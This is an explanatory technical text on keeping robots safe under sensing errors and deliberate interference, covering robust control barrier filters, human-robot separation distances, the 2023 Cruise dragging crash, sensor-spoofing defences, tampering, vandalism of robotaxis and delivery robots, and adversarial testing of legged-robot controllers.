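*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) presents two filters. The first, DMR-CBF, takes the worst case over all possible states only for the part of the safety condition that the command does not affect, and computes the command's effect at the estimated state. The software can then check whether the chosen command is safe for every possible state, and the guarantee applies only when this check succeeds. The second, NMR-CBF, replaces the worst-case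 calculation with a neural network and has no formal guarantee.

A simulated quadrotor flew past an obstacle 1,000 times with each filter. The results below are for the larger of the two reported error levels.

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, both weights 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
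| Nanayakkara and colleagues, both weights 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| One command for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

No failures in 1,000 runs means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3% for errors of this kind. The error in each run was a fixed offset drawn from within the bound given to the filters. The comparison therefore tests how well a filter uses a correct bound, which may not be available for a real sensor in fog.

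Rober and colleagues also tested the learned filter on a Unitree Go2 that had to pass two obstacles. The robot tracked its position from its own leg and motion sensors, which underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The plain filter was safe in seven of ten trials and the learned one in all ten. If the two were equally safe, all three failures would fall on the same filter 21% of the time by chance. The recorded paths are better evidence of a difference, since they show the robot avoiding obstacles at the wrong places when it used the plain filter.

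The error bound in these trials grew with the distance the robot walked, because an 18% error is 18 cm after one metre and 90 cm after five.

### Five ways for sensing to fail

| Failure | Example | Can an error bound describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Distance readings scatter by 3 cm | Yes, as a peak or a probability |
| Delay | A person's position is 0.3 s old | Yes, if the age and the person's top speed have limits |
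| Hidden region | A doorway or the far side of a van | No, because there is no estimate to correct |
| Degraded sensor | Fog, dust, glare or glass | Only if the robot can tell how bad the readings are |
| Confident misclassification | The software labels a person as a shadow | No, because the error is not a distance |

When a robot and a person move towards each other, a delayed sensor reading overstates the gap between them by the delay multiplied by their closing speed. If the robot moves at 1.5 m/s and the person walks at 1.6 m/s, a reading 0.3 s old overstates the gap by 0.93 m. Prediction can correct part of this error, but errors in the person's estimated speed then matter as well. *Observer-Based Environment Robust Control Barrier Functions for Safety-critical Control with Dynamic Obstacles* (2024) therefore requires bounds on the errors in both the estimated state of the surroundings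 and its estimated rate of change.

Fog and dust scatter laser light, which creates false obstacles nearby and hides real ones farther away. If the robot can determine that it would still detect a person at 3 m but not at 5 m, it can treat everything beyond 3 m as hidden. It can do the same with the part of a camera image that glare has washed out. Clean glass is harder to handle because the reading looks normal. Most of the laser light goes through the glass, so the scanner may report the wall behind a glass door instead of the door, an error equal to the depth of the room.

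Misclassification matters less if a filter keeps the robot away from all occupied space, whatever the label. However, the robot will then also stop for plastic bags, and it still needs labels to predict movement, for example to distinguish a person who might step forward from a fixed post. Software that flags unfamiliar images may catch some wrong labels, but a network can also mislabel a familiar scene. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that an early perception error may do no harm until the robot touches something several steps later. An error bound based on ordinary use also does not cover readings that an attacker has falsified.

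Dean and colleagues use their barrier condition to calculate how much error from a learned perception model the filter can tolerate. Developers can then collect training data until the model's error stays below that limit. The result applies to the situations the data cover.

A filter can also use learned perception that has no guarantee of its own. Yang and colleagues had their humanoid walk outdoors among pedestrians using only its onboard sensors. Their probability bound needs limits on the variance of h and on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step, and they derived both limits from the robot's own walking. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the filter computes h without that person, and the bound does not cover a collision with them.

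### How far to stay from a person

Industrial robots that work near people without a fence need a minimum separation. The robot must come to a stop before a person walking towards it can reach it:

S = K·(T_r + T_s) + v·T_r + B + C

K is the person's speed and v the robot's. T_r is the time to react, T_s the time to stop, B the robot's braking distance and C the sum of the allowances. For a robot at 1.0 m/s that takes 0.1 s to react and 0.4 s to stop, with 0.3 m of allowances and a person at 1.6 m/s:

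S = 1.6·0.5 + 1.0·0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 m

The braking distance is 0.2 m because the robot averages half its speed while it slows down evenly.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, adopted this calculation from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The allowances cover how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, the uncertainty in the person's position, and the uncertainty in the robot's position. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the calculation assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. This figure comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective sensors, revised in 2024. For quick hand and arm movements, ISO 13855 uses 2.0 m/s, which would raise the distance in the example to 1.6 m.

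A speed of 1.6 m/s is slightly above the 1.5 m/s that the IEEE overview lists as an average at pedestrian crossings. It is a reasonable upper limit for trained adults on a factory floor but a poor one for a school corridor. A runner at 4 m/s covers 2.0 m while the robot reacts and stops, which raises the required separation to 2.6 m.

Slow perception increases the separation required because the robot and the person both keep moving while the software reacts. If the software needs 0.3 s to react instead of 0.1 s, the separation grows from 1.4 m to 1.92 m for a walker and from 2.6 m to 3.6 m for a runner. The formula also covers only the robot's motion, so a person who keeps walking can still bump into the robot after it has stopped.

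### People the robot cannot detect yet

The cautious rule is to assume that someone may step out of any blind spot at any moment. The robot's speed then depends on its sight distance, which is the distance along its path to the nearest place where a hidden person could appear. The table gives solutions to the separation formula for the delivery robot, which has a 0.1 s delay, braking of 3 m/s², 0.10 m of range error and a top speed of 1.5 m/s.

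| Sight distance | Person steps out and stands still | Person walks at the robot, 1.6 m/s | Person runs at the robot, 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.28 m/s | 0.35 m/s | 0 |
| 1.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.94 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.42 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.94 m/s |
| 3.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.49 m/s |

On a street with a doorway or a parked van every few steps, sight distance may stay near 1 m. The robot then takes 13 seconds to cover 20 m at full speed, 21 seconds if it allows for walkers and 59 seconds if it allows for runners.

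Besides slowing down, a robot can keep away from the building line, carry its sensors higher or use a fixed camera at a blind corner. It can also use what it observed earlier. If the space behind a van was empty one second ago and nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s, anyone hidden there now must be within 1.6 m of an edge the robot could not observe. If someone walked behind the van two seconds ago, the robot should keep them in its calculation.

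The argument for weaker assumptions is that hardly anyone runs out of a doorway in front of a robot, because most people notice it and stop. A robot crawling along a narrow pavement also gets in pedestrians' way and may force them to step into the road. But the people who don't notice the robot include small children and blind people, who are among the least able to protect themselves.

A maker could guarantee a full stop for walkers and state a maximum impact speed for runners, as long as the claim distinguishes between them. Suppose the robot can see 1 m ahead and drives at 0.94 m/s, slow enough to stop for a walker. If a runner comes out at 4 m/s, the two collide while the robot is still moving at about 0.6 m/s. If the robot had been driving at 1.5 m/s, it would have hit the runner at about 1.25 m/s, with four times the kinetic energy.

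### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m (20 feet).

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two documents into a single timeline and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

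| Seconds from impact | Event | Response of the taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk and crosses the taxi's lane | Predicts that she will be clear in time and accelerates from 9 to 22 km/h |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's could meet | Does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | Holds its speed at 28 km/h |
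| −2.0 | She is still close to the Nissan | Loses track of her, then detects her on and off |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead | Does not brake yet |
| −0.25 | The taxi is travelling at 31 km/h | Detects occupied space, steers and brakes |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h | Registers a collision on the side |
| 1.8 | The taxi stops with her underneath | Starts to pull over |
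| 5.8 | The wheels turn at different rates | Detects a fault and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest | |

The taxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, but when the tracking failed, its software did not keep track of the region where she might still be. Such a region would have helped only if it grew fast enough, because a person who has just been hit by a car can move much faster than 1.6 m/s. Koopman argues that a collision in the next lane is a reason to slow down whatever the software predicts. The taxi eventually braked because its software detected an unidentified object in its path, which did not require recognising a person.

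The collision software used the pedestrian's last tracked position to determine where the impact had occurred. By then she was so close to the car that its laser scanners detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified it as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane.

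The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and reached 12 km/h (7.7 mph). A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. It stopped the taxi early because her body was holding back a wheel and it treated the resistance as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

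According to Exponent, the first impact may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman cites another passage of the same analysis, according to which braking when she entered the lane would have prevented contact. The distances are compatible with both conclusions. To stop within 6.6 m from 8.2 m/s, a car has to brake at 5.2 m/s² if it reacts at once, and at 8.3 m/s² if it takes 0.3 s to react. Dry tyres can provide either, but the taxi averaged only about 4.7 m/s² in its actual stop. At that rate, it would still have hit her even if it had reacted at once, but at about 2.5 m/s instead of 8.3 m/s.

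The dragging is less disputed. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking. It found no hardware or software fault that contributed, so every component may have worked as designed. It also found that the unreliable classification did not affect the decision to pull over, because the software treats every object that is not a vehicle as a pedestrian. The decisive error was in her position, which the software reduced to either "front" or "side" without retaining the uncertainty.

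A measurement-robust rule would have required a response that was safe for every position of the person consistent with the sensor readings. A leg beside the front of the car did not rule out a person under it, so the taxi would have stayed where it was. Standing still can block traffic, and Koopman notes that Cruise taxis had already drawn heavy criticism for this. He recommends a short wait for remote staff after any collision. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

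## Deliberate physical interference

An adversary is a person who tries to make a robot fail by choosing its disturbances or falsifying its readings. Some guarantees are as strong against an adversary as against accidents. For example, a filter that keeps the wheeled robot safe under every push of up to 60 N works whether the push is accidental or deliberate. A guarantee that relies on how often something happens is much weaker against an adversary, who decides how often it happens.

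### When someone chooses the disturbance

The delivery robot's record allows range errors of more than 0.10 m in at most 1 of 10,000 stops. The evidence for that figure would come from stops when nobody was trying to cause an error, but someone who can falsify the readings can cause one at every stop.

Deliberate interference also makes rare combinations of conditions likely. Suppose that in any given minute there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a push near 60 N, a 1 in 200 chance that the robot is at the very edge of its safe set, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that its range sensor overstates the distance by 10 cm. If the three are independent, they coincide on average once in two billion minutes. A fleet of a thousand robots, each working ten hours a day, would encounter that combination about once in nine years, whereas an adversary might arrange it in an afternoon.

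The adversary can also wait until the robot is near the edge of its safe set. When the wheeled robot drives at 1.5 m/s, the impulse needed to make it hit a wall drops from 57 N·s at 1 m from the wall to 3 N·s at 0.40 m.

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300, even if the adversary learns nothing from the failures. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police attribute about 30 attacks on Waymo's driverless taxis to one man. The attacks began in September 2026, when the service opened in Denver. No earlier data could have predicted their rate, because it depended on one person's decision.

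Adversaries differ in purpose and knowledge. A passer-by who kicks a delivery robot may know nothing about its software, a protester with a traffic cone knows one useful fact about it, and a maintenance technician may know the whole design. Researchers who want a proof usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the system and limit only what the attacker can access. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, assume an attacker who knows the robot's state, equations of motion and defence strategy, but can falsify only a fixed number of sensors. A proof based on these assumptions remains valid if the design leaks, but no longer applies if the attacker can falsify more sensors than assumed.

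### What each kind of access breaks

| Access | Examples | Premise that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the surroundings | Cones around a car, oil on a floor, misleading road markings | The model of the robot's motion or the state estimate; sometimes none |
| Reaching sensors from a distance | Laser light, sound, counterfeit satellite signals | The state estimate is close enough to the truth |
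| Touching or lifting the robot | Kicks, tape over a camera, carrying the robot away | The disturbance stays within its bound; the state estimate; the safe starting state |
| Opening the robot | Altered software, replaced sensors, damaged brakes | Any of them, including that the motors carry out the command |

Oil on the floor lengthens a robot's stopping distance, just as wet leaves do, and can break an assumption behind its safety guarantee. An adversary can also immobilise a robotaxi with a cone, because stopping is the car's safe response. In that case, every assumption holds and so does the guarantee against collisions.

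Touching a robot can interfere with its sensing as well as exceed the disturbance bound. If someone carries the delivery robot 3 m while its wheels are still, the wheel sensors register no movement, and a position estimate based on them is wrong by 3 m. The robot may be at the top of a flight of steps that its software places 3 m away. Tape over a camera affects the image much as mud does, but a person can choose to cover the camera that faces the danger.

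### Attacks on sensors from a distance

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robot sensors. A false reading can lead to a false estimate and then to a wrong movement, but not every attack's effects spread that far.

Researchers have used sound to produce stable false readings in inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. According to Feng and colleagues, such attacks can make a drone lose control of its orientation and even let the attacker control its movement. Attacks on lidar, which maps the surroundings with laser pulses, can put false points in the scan. These points can create false obstacles or make real ones appear to move or disappear, and one experiment showed that they could also change the decisions of driving software.

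Counterfeit satellite signals can shift a vehicle's estimated position, although the receiver and the vehicle's other sensors limit how far. In tests, the shift made automated vehicles leave their intended path. It also disrupted the lidar software's correction for the vehicle's own motion, causing the software to miss or misplace important objects. In a simulation of a complete driving system, a false position led to red-light violations. The simulation shows a weakness in the software, but it does not show how easily someone could exploit it against a moving car on a street.

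If an attack makes a safety filter detect a false obstacle, the robot brakes or swerves, which can strand it or cause a collision from behind. If the attack hides a real obstacle, the robot may drive into it. False motion readings are especially dangerous for a humanoid. For the robot with its mass at a height of 0.9 m, an error of 0.33 m/s in the measured speed shifts the calculated capture point by 10 cm, the full length of foot in front of the mass. The robot may then take an unnecessary step or fail to take a necessary one.

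A monitor that checks each sensor for unusual statistics can catch crude attacks. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Safety Filter* that it fails against an intelligent adversary, who might replay readings from normal operation. They instead compare the sensors' readings with one another and with the equations of motion, which forces the adversary to make several signals agree.

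### How many false sensors a robot can tolerate

Suppose the wheeled robot has two distance sensors facing the same wall. One reads 1.0 m and the other 2.0 m, and an adversary may have falsified one of them. The software can detect that something is wrong but cannot determine which reading is right.

If at most one sensor is false, a third sensor that reads 1.0 m establishes that the wall is 1.0 m away, because the two that agree cannot both be false. But if the adversary may control two of the three, the matching pair could be false and the wall could be 2.0 m away.

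| Distance sensors | Most that can be false | Attack detectable? | Distance recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 | No | No |

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that when an adversary can falsify up to s sensors, software can always recover the system's exact state if and only if the system remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed. This property is called 2s-sparse observability.

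The number is 2s because two different states might both fit the readings, each if a different group of s sensors is false. The readings from all the sensors outside the two groups fit both states. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. Otherwise, the adversary can choose readings that fit both. Once the adversary controls half the sensors, the two groups can include every sensor on the robot, so recovery is impossible. Detecting an attack requires less redundancy. As Tan and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper, the system has to remain observable after the removal of any s sensors.

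Having many sensors does not guarantee recovery. The 2024 paper simulates a vehicle with eight, two for each of its position and speed along two axes. A single false sensor, though far fewer than half, can be enough to hide the vehicle's position. The other six sensors cannot determine position along an axis without the two that measure it, because speed readings show only how position changes. Speed is easier to protect because the software can also calculate it from successive positions. With one false sensor, the researchers could therefore guarantee a speed limit in every case, but not that the vehicle would stay within a given area.

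The rule also counts affected sensors rather than attacks. If a robot has three satellite receivers, one counterfeit signal can mislead them all. In that case s is 3, and the extra receivers give no protection against the attack. A satellite receiver, a lidar and wheel sensors would be harder to deceive at the same time.

Shoukry and Tabuada's proof applies to systems with linear equations of motion and no measurement noise, and it assumes that the set of sensors the adversary can reach doesn't change. Recovering the state can also take too long. Mao, Mitra and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of sensors grows. A search that leaves out 3 of 8 sensors has 56 combinations to check, and one that leaves out 10 of 40 has about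 850 million. Mao and colleagues also found a fast method for systems in which at least 2s + 1 sensors can observe each independent component of the motion, where s is the maximum number of sensors the adversary can corrupt.

### The secure safety filter

A robot can sometimes act safely without knowing its exact state. If the wheeled robot gets two readings of its distance to a wall, 1.0 m and 2.0 m, and at most one is false, it can drive as if the wall were 1.0 m away. If the true distance is 2.0 m, the robot only brakes earlier than necessary.

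The secure safety filter in the 2025 drone paper applies this idea to the robot's whole state. At each control cycle, the software does the following:

1. It takes the most recent readings and commands and forms every combination of sensors that leaves out s of them.
2. For each combination, it calculates the state that best fits the readings and the equations of motion.
3. It discards a combination if even the best fit needs more noise than the sensors' noise bound allows, since at least one of those sensors must be false.
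4. It calculates where the robot would be now for each remaining state.
5. It selects the command closest to the task controller's that satisfies the barrier condition for all of them.

At least one combination contains only intact sensors, so the possible states always include the true one. Noise makes each combination give a small region of possible states instead of a single point, and the filter adds a margin for this.

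In the 2024 simulation, an adversary falsified three of the vehicle's eight sensors so that their readings matched a plausible false journey. The software produced a list of four possible starting states but could not identify the true one. Its commands kept both the true and the false journey inside the permitted area.

Tan and colleagues then tested the 2025 filter on a Holybro X500 quadrotor. The drone flew around a square area 6 m across, on a path whose corners were 20 cm from the boundary. As with the simulated vehicle, the filter received two readings each of position and speed along two axes. The researchers falsified one position reading in four ways.

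| False position reading | With a plain filter | With the secure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 2.5 m | Left the area | Returned and resumed its path |
| Random noise, typically 0.75 m | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
| A quarter of the true value | Left the area | Returned and resumed its path |
| True value plus 1.5 m | Left the area | Returned, but stayed away from one side |

The last case was the hardest because a position reading that is always 1.5 m too high still changes at the right rate. The filter can't rule it out by comparing it with the speed readings, as it can with a position reading that stays constant while the drone is moving. It therefore has to keep both possible positions inside the area, so it stops the drone about 1.5 m short of the boundary on that side.

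These tests are weaker evidence than real attacks on the sensors would be. The drone carried two sets of sensors, but in the reported flights the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, and onboard software altered one of the copies. Two real sensors differ slightly even when nobody interferes, which makes a false reading harder to identify. The flight controller that kept the drone level also had its true readings throughout. The guarantee covered one false reading out of eight, whereas a counterfeit satellite signal could alter position and speed along both axes. Tan and colleagues list physical attacks and independent sensors as future work.

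Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, extend the method to nonlinear equations of motion, which describe most robots better than linear ones do. They tested the extended method in a simulation of a wheeled vehicle.

### When no command is safe for every possible state

The theorem behind the drone filter assumes that in every control cycle at least one command satisfies all the barrier conditions. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify in general, and that under some attacks the system is "doomed to take the risk of being unsafe" whatever the command.

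Suppose the sensor readings fit both a drone drifting out over the right-hand boundary and one drifting out over the left-hand boundary. The first case requires a command to the left and the second a command to the right, so no calculation can find a command that works for both.

In the drone tests, the fallback was to command zero speed. That suits an empty area with fixed boundaries, but a drone hovering in the path of another aircraft is not safe. Stopping also depends on the controller measuring the drone's speed correctly.

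Even when a safe command exists, the adversary may still disrupt the robot's operation. If one of the wheeled robot's two sensors reads 0.1 m, the robot has to stop, even though the wall may be 5 m away.

### Damage below the filter

Someone who alters a robot's brakes, motor drives or motors can make the filter's command produce a different motion.

If someone halves the wheeled robot's braking force to 90 N, its brakes slow it at 1.5 m/s² instead of 3 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, the filter still places the edge of the safe set 0.375 m from the wall, but a robot that starts to brake there hits the wall at about 1.06 m/s. A tenth of a second after braking starts, the software could detect the problem by comparing the measured speed of 1.35 m/s with the expected 1.20 m/s. By then the robot is 0.23 m from the wall and needs 0.61 m to stop. If someone has cut the brake lines, the filter's braking commands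 have no effect.

Feng and colleagues describe similar risks in the electronics. An altered motor controller can override higher-level commands and disable its own limits on speed and torque. A false signal could release a joint lock on an arm holding a heavy load and drop the load. Replaced sensors hide the damage. If their readings show a normal stop, all the values in the filter's calculation are consistent even though the robot is still rolling.

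A second filter upstream of the damaged parts does not help, because its commands still pass through them. Protection requires a separate way to stop the machine. Feng and colleagues advise against emergency stops that depend solely on commands from the ordinary control software. A spring-applied brake needs power to stay open, so it closes when someone cuts its cable. It still fails if someone removes the spring or greases the disc.

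### Tamper detection and its limits

Someone has to inspect a seal to learn that a cover has been opened. A switch under the cover can alert the operator at once, but only while it has power. Secure boot checks a cryptographic signature on each piece of software before running it, and remote attestation lets another computer verify some properties of the software on the robot.

Each method checks only part of the machine. Feng and colleagues note that secure boot does not automatically cover a neural network that the robot loads after start-up. A chip that proves its identity does not prove that the rest of the robot is intact. Neither method detects a loose brake cable. Unusual power use, heat or vibration can reveal physical changes, but these signals alone cannot distinguish sabotage from wear.

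False alarms limit how sensitive a tamper detector can be. Suppose a fleet of 5,000 delivery robots has cover switches that each give one false alarm in 1,000 days. The operator receives about 150 false alarms a month. If real tampering occurs once a month, staff have to investigate all 151 alarms to be sure of finding it, and they may stop taking alarms seriously.

A functional test can detect weak brakes whether the cause is sabotage or rust. Before each trip, the delivery robot could brake hard in a clear space and compare its deceleration with the 3 m/s² in its record. The comparison needs a sensor that whoever sabotaged the brakes is unlikely to have altered, and the test cannot detect damage that occurs after departure.

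### Interference with robots in public

In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. According to Cuthbertson's *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car cannot pass. A man in Denver reportedly used his own car and a ring of cones to trap Waymo taxis before throwing eggs at them. Waymo says cleaning costs $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. Prosecutors declined to file charges because they found no damage, although Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that they were still collecting evidence in late November 2026.

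A person can stop a robotaxi with their body as effectively as with a cone. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a January incident in which a man punched the windows of a robotaxi with three passengers inside. The car would not move while he was close. Support staff told the passengers to stay inside, and after six minutes the man stepped far enough away for the car to leave. In May, according to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, a man stopped a robotaxi in San Francisco by holding its front bumper, and he and another man then smashed the windscreen. The passenger asked support staff to move the car, but they refused because it was blocked.

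In both cases, the car satisfied a guarantee against hitting people, but that guarantee did not cover the danger to its passengers. Developers could let the car drive away from an attacker, even at some risk of hitting him. But software that may drive at people when it detects an attack will sometimes do so by mistake, and an adversary could try to provoke it. Reversing slowly through clear space, or letting remote staff approve an escape route, would carry less risk. Passengers disagree about the danger. One told reporters that he had stopped using the taxis at night. When five people on electric bikes surrounded another passenger's car, he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked.

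Some attacks damage the robot itself. In January 2025, a crowd in Los Angeles surrounded an empty robotaxi at a red light, tore off a door and flattened at least one tyre, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Group vandalizes Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles' Beverly Grove neighborhood, police say* (2025). A flat tyre changes how a car brakes and steers, so the software's model of how the car moves remains wrong after the crowd leaves.

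Delivery robots are easier targets because they are small and slow. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes people kicking them, tipping them over and, in Miami, trying to throw one off a bridge. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement, and the video had nearly 2.5 million views. Such videos may encourage imitation, so attacks on different robots may not be independent events. An analyst quoted in the article estimates that about 5,000 delivery robots operate in the United States, mostly without incident, but doesn't give the number of attacks needed to calculate a rate.

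A robot's safety record in one place may not carry over to another. In *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*, Jacobs recalls hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that crossed Canada and parts of Europe safely. People in the United States destroyed it within days of its arrival.

### The pushed humanoid in Saratov

A video from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, spread widely in early September 2026. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* describes a customer who offers his hand to a humanoid robot, gets no response and pushes it lightly. The robot then moves towards him, swinging its arms and kicking, until an employee grabs it from behind. Nobody reported an injury.

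The footage does not show why the robot moved as it did. ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* found no public technical explanation that would show whether the cause was a fault, a pre-programmed routine, an attempt to regain balance or a person with a remote control. Some reports suggested that the robot was a Unitree G1, but no one has confirmed this. The scene may have been staged, since the shop has a commercial interest in the attention and, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem*, often uses the robot in humorous advertising, including a series in which it goes on a date.

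Balance recovery explains only part of the video. A push from the front moves a robot's capture point backwards, so its first recovery step should be away from the person who pushed it. A controller that overcorrects could then send it forwards, and flailing limbs are common when a humanoid is close to falling. But a robot regaining its balance would not usually move towards one person after another for several seconds. A log of the robot's commands, joint torques and any remote-control signals could show which explanation is right.

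## Testing whether the bounds hold and what happens beyond them

Suppose someone pushes the delivery robot with 60 N in a test hall and it stops before hitting the wall. That test covers only one push, so the maker needs separate tests to find out how hard people push on the street, whether 60 N from another side would cause a crash, and how badly the robot would fail at 90 N.

### Three questions and three procedures

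To test whether pushes stay within a 60 N bound in practice, a team fixes the bound first, then logs every push on ordinary trips, including pushes with no visible effect, and counts the trips with a push above 60 N. If none of 400 independent trips has such a push, the 3/n rule puts the share of trips that do below 0.75%. This figure can be too low if the force sensor reads no higher than 60 N, because it will record a 90 N push as 60 N. It can also be too low because people may leave a robot alone while an employee walks behind it, so the observer should keep out of sight on some trips.

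The robot is safe everywhere inside the bound only if it stays safe in the worst case. Testers search in simulation for the direction, height, timing and duration of the disturbance that bring the robot closest to failure, then repeat the worst cases on the hardware. One confirmed failure inside the bound disproves the guarantee, even if it would rarely occur in service.

To learn how the robot fails outside the bound, the testers raise the disturbance past it in steps and measure the harm. The figures below are for the wheeled robot with a filter that accounts for a steady 60 N push and starts full braking 0.56 m from a wall.

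| Steady push | Speed when it hits the wall |
|---|---|
| 61 N | 0.14 m/s |
| 72 N | 0.47 m/s |
| 90 N | 0.75 m/s |
| 120 N | 1.06 m/s |

This robot fails gradually, hitting the wall at 90 N with a quarter of the kinetic energy it had when it began to brake. A humanoid, by contrast, falls from its full height if a blow is even slightly larger than it can absorb. When testers push a humanoid past its bound, they need to record where it falls and how hard it lands.

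### The ETH Zurich attack study

A study from ETH Zurich is the clearest demonstration of how much random pushing can miss. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked two walking controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The simpler one was a small neural network without any terrain sensing. In simulation, it walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while the researchers pushed its body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. They used four standard tests:

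- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a random push that changed every two seconds
- a push at full strength whose direction changed at random every two seconds
- a single random push lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The researchers then trained a second network to choose the push at every control step from the robot's current posture and motion. With the same 100 N limit, this network made the robot fall every time.

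Both results are correct. A thousand trials without a fall show that random pushes of this kind cause a fall less than 0.3% of the time. But a guarantee for every push up to 100 N would have been false, and the standard tests did not reveal this. The adversary's 100% success rate does not measure how often the robot would fail in normal use, because a passer-by cannot read the robot's joint angles and adjust a push many times a second.

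Shi and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the simulated robot fall. Each had five minutes with joysticks that controlled the pushes and could override the robot's sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded. The robot survived their attacks for averages of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.38 seconds for a learned adversary. For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave that adversary no joint readings and let it change its attack only five times a second.

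The result suggests that pushing a robot by hand is an unreliable way to test its controller, because experienced people are poor at finding the weak points. It is weaker evidence that a robot is safe from deliberate attackers, because they can practise for longer than five minutes and share what works.

### Small errors in combination

The second controller had been used successfully in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves run by the US defence research agency. The adversary did not need large forces against this controller. It sent speed commands of up to 0.5 m/s and turning commands of up to 0.5 rad/s, and added an error of up to 3° to the robot's measured orientation. Each input could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds.

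The robot lost its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in the laboratory, where the researchers stopped the test before it hit the floor. When they scaled the orientation error down to 2°, it stayed upright in both.

An error of 3° is realistic. When Shi and colleagues compared the robot's own estimate with motion-capture measurements as it walked across a flat indoor floor, the difference peaked at almost 3°. However, such errors rarely coincide with the worst possible commands in ordinary walking. A limit of 2° is not necessarily safe either, because the researchers only scaled down an attack designed for 3°, and a new search with a 2° limit might have found a different attack.

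In simulation, they also tried each kind of attack separately and added a third kind, forces of up to 15 N on the feet. Commands, orientation errors and forces each failed to bring the robot down on their own, but every combination of two or more succeeded. Tests that varied one disturbance at a time would therefore have passed this controller.

Some attacks used the surroundings. On simulated stairs, an adversary with terrain data turned the robot towards the edge and then made it fall. The method also made a simulated Unitree A1 fall, even though its controller plans movements from equations of motion, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks.

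### What retraining repaired

Shi and colleagues then retrained the contest controller in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with learned attacks in 5% of cases. New adversaries could not make the retrained controller fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator pushed it. Retraining had little effect on how accurately the controller followed speed commands, changing the average error by at most 0.008 m/s on the four terrains tested.

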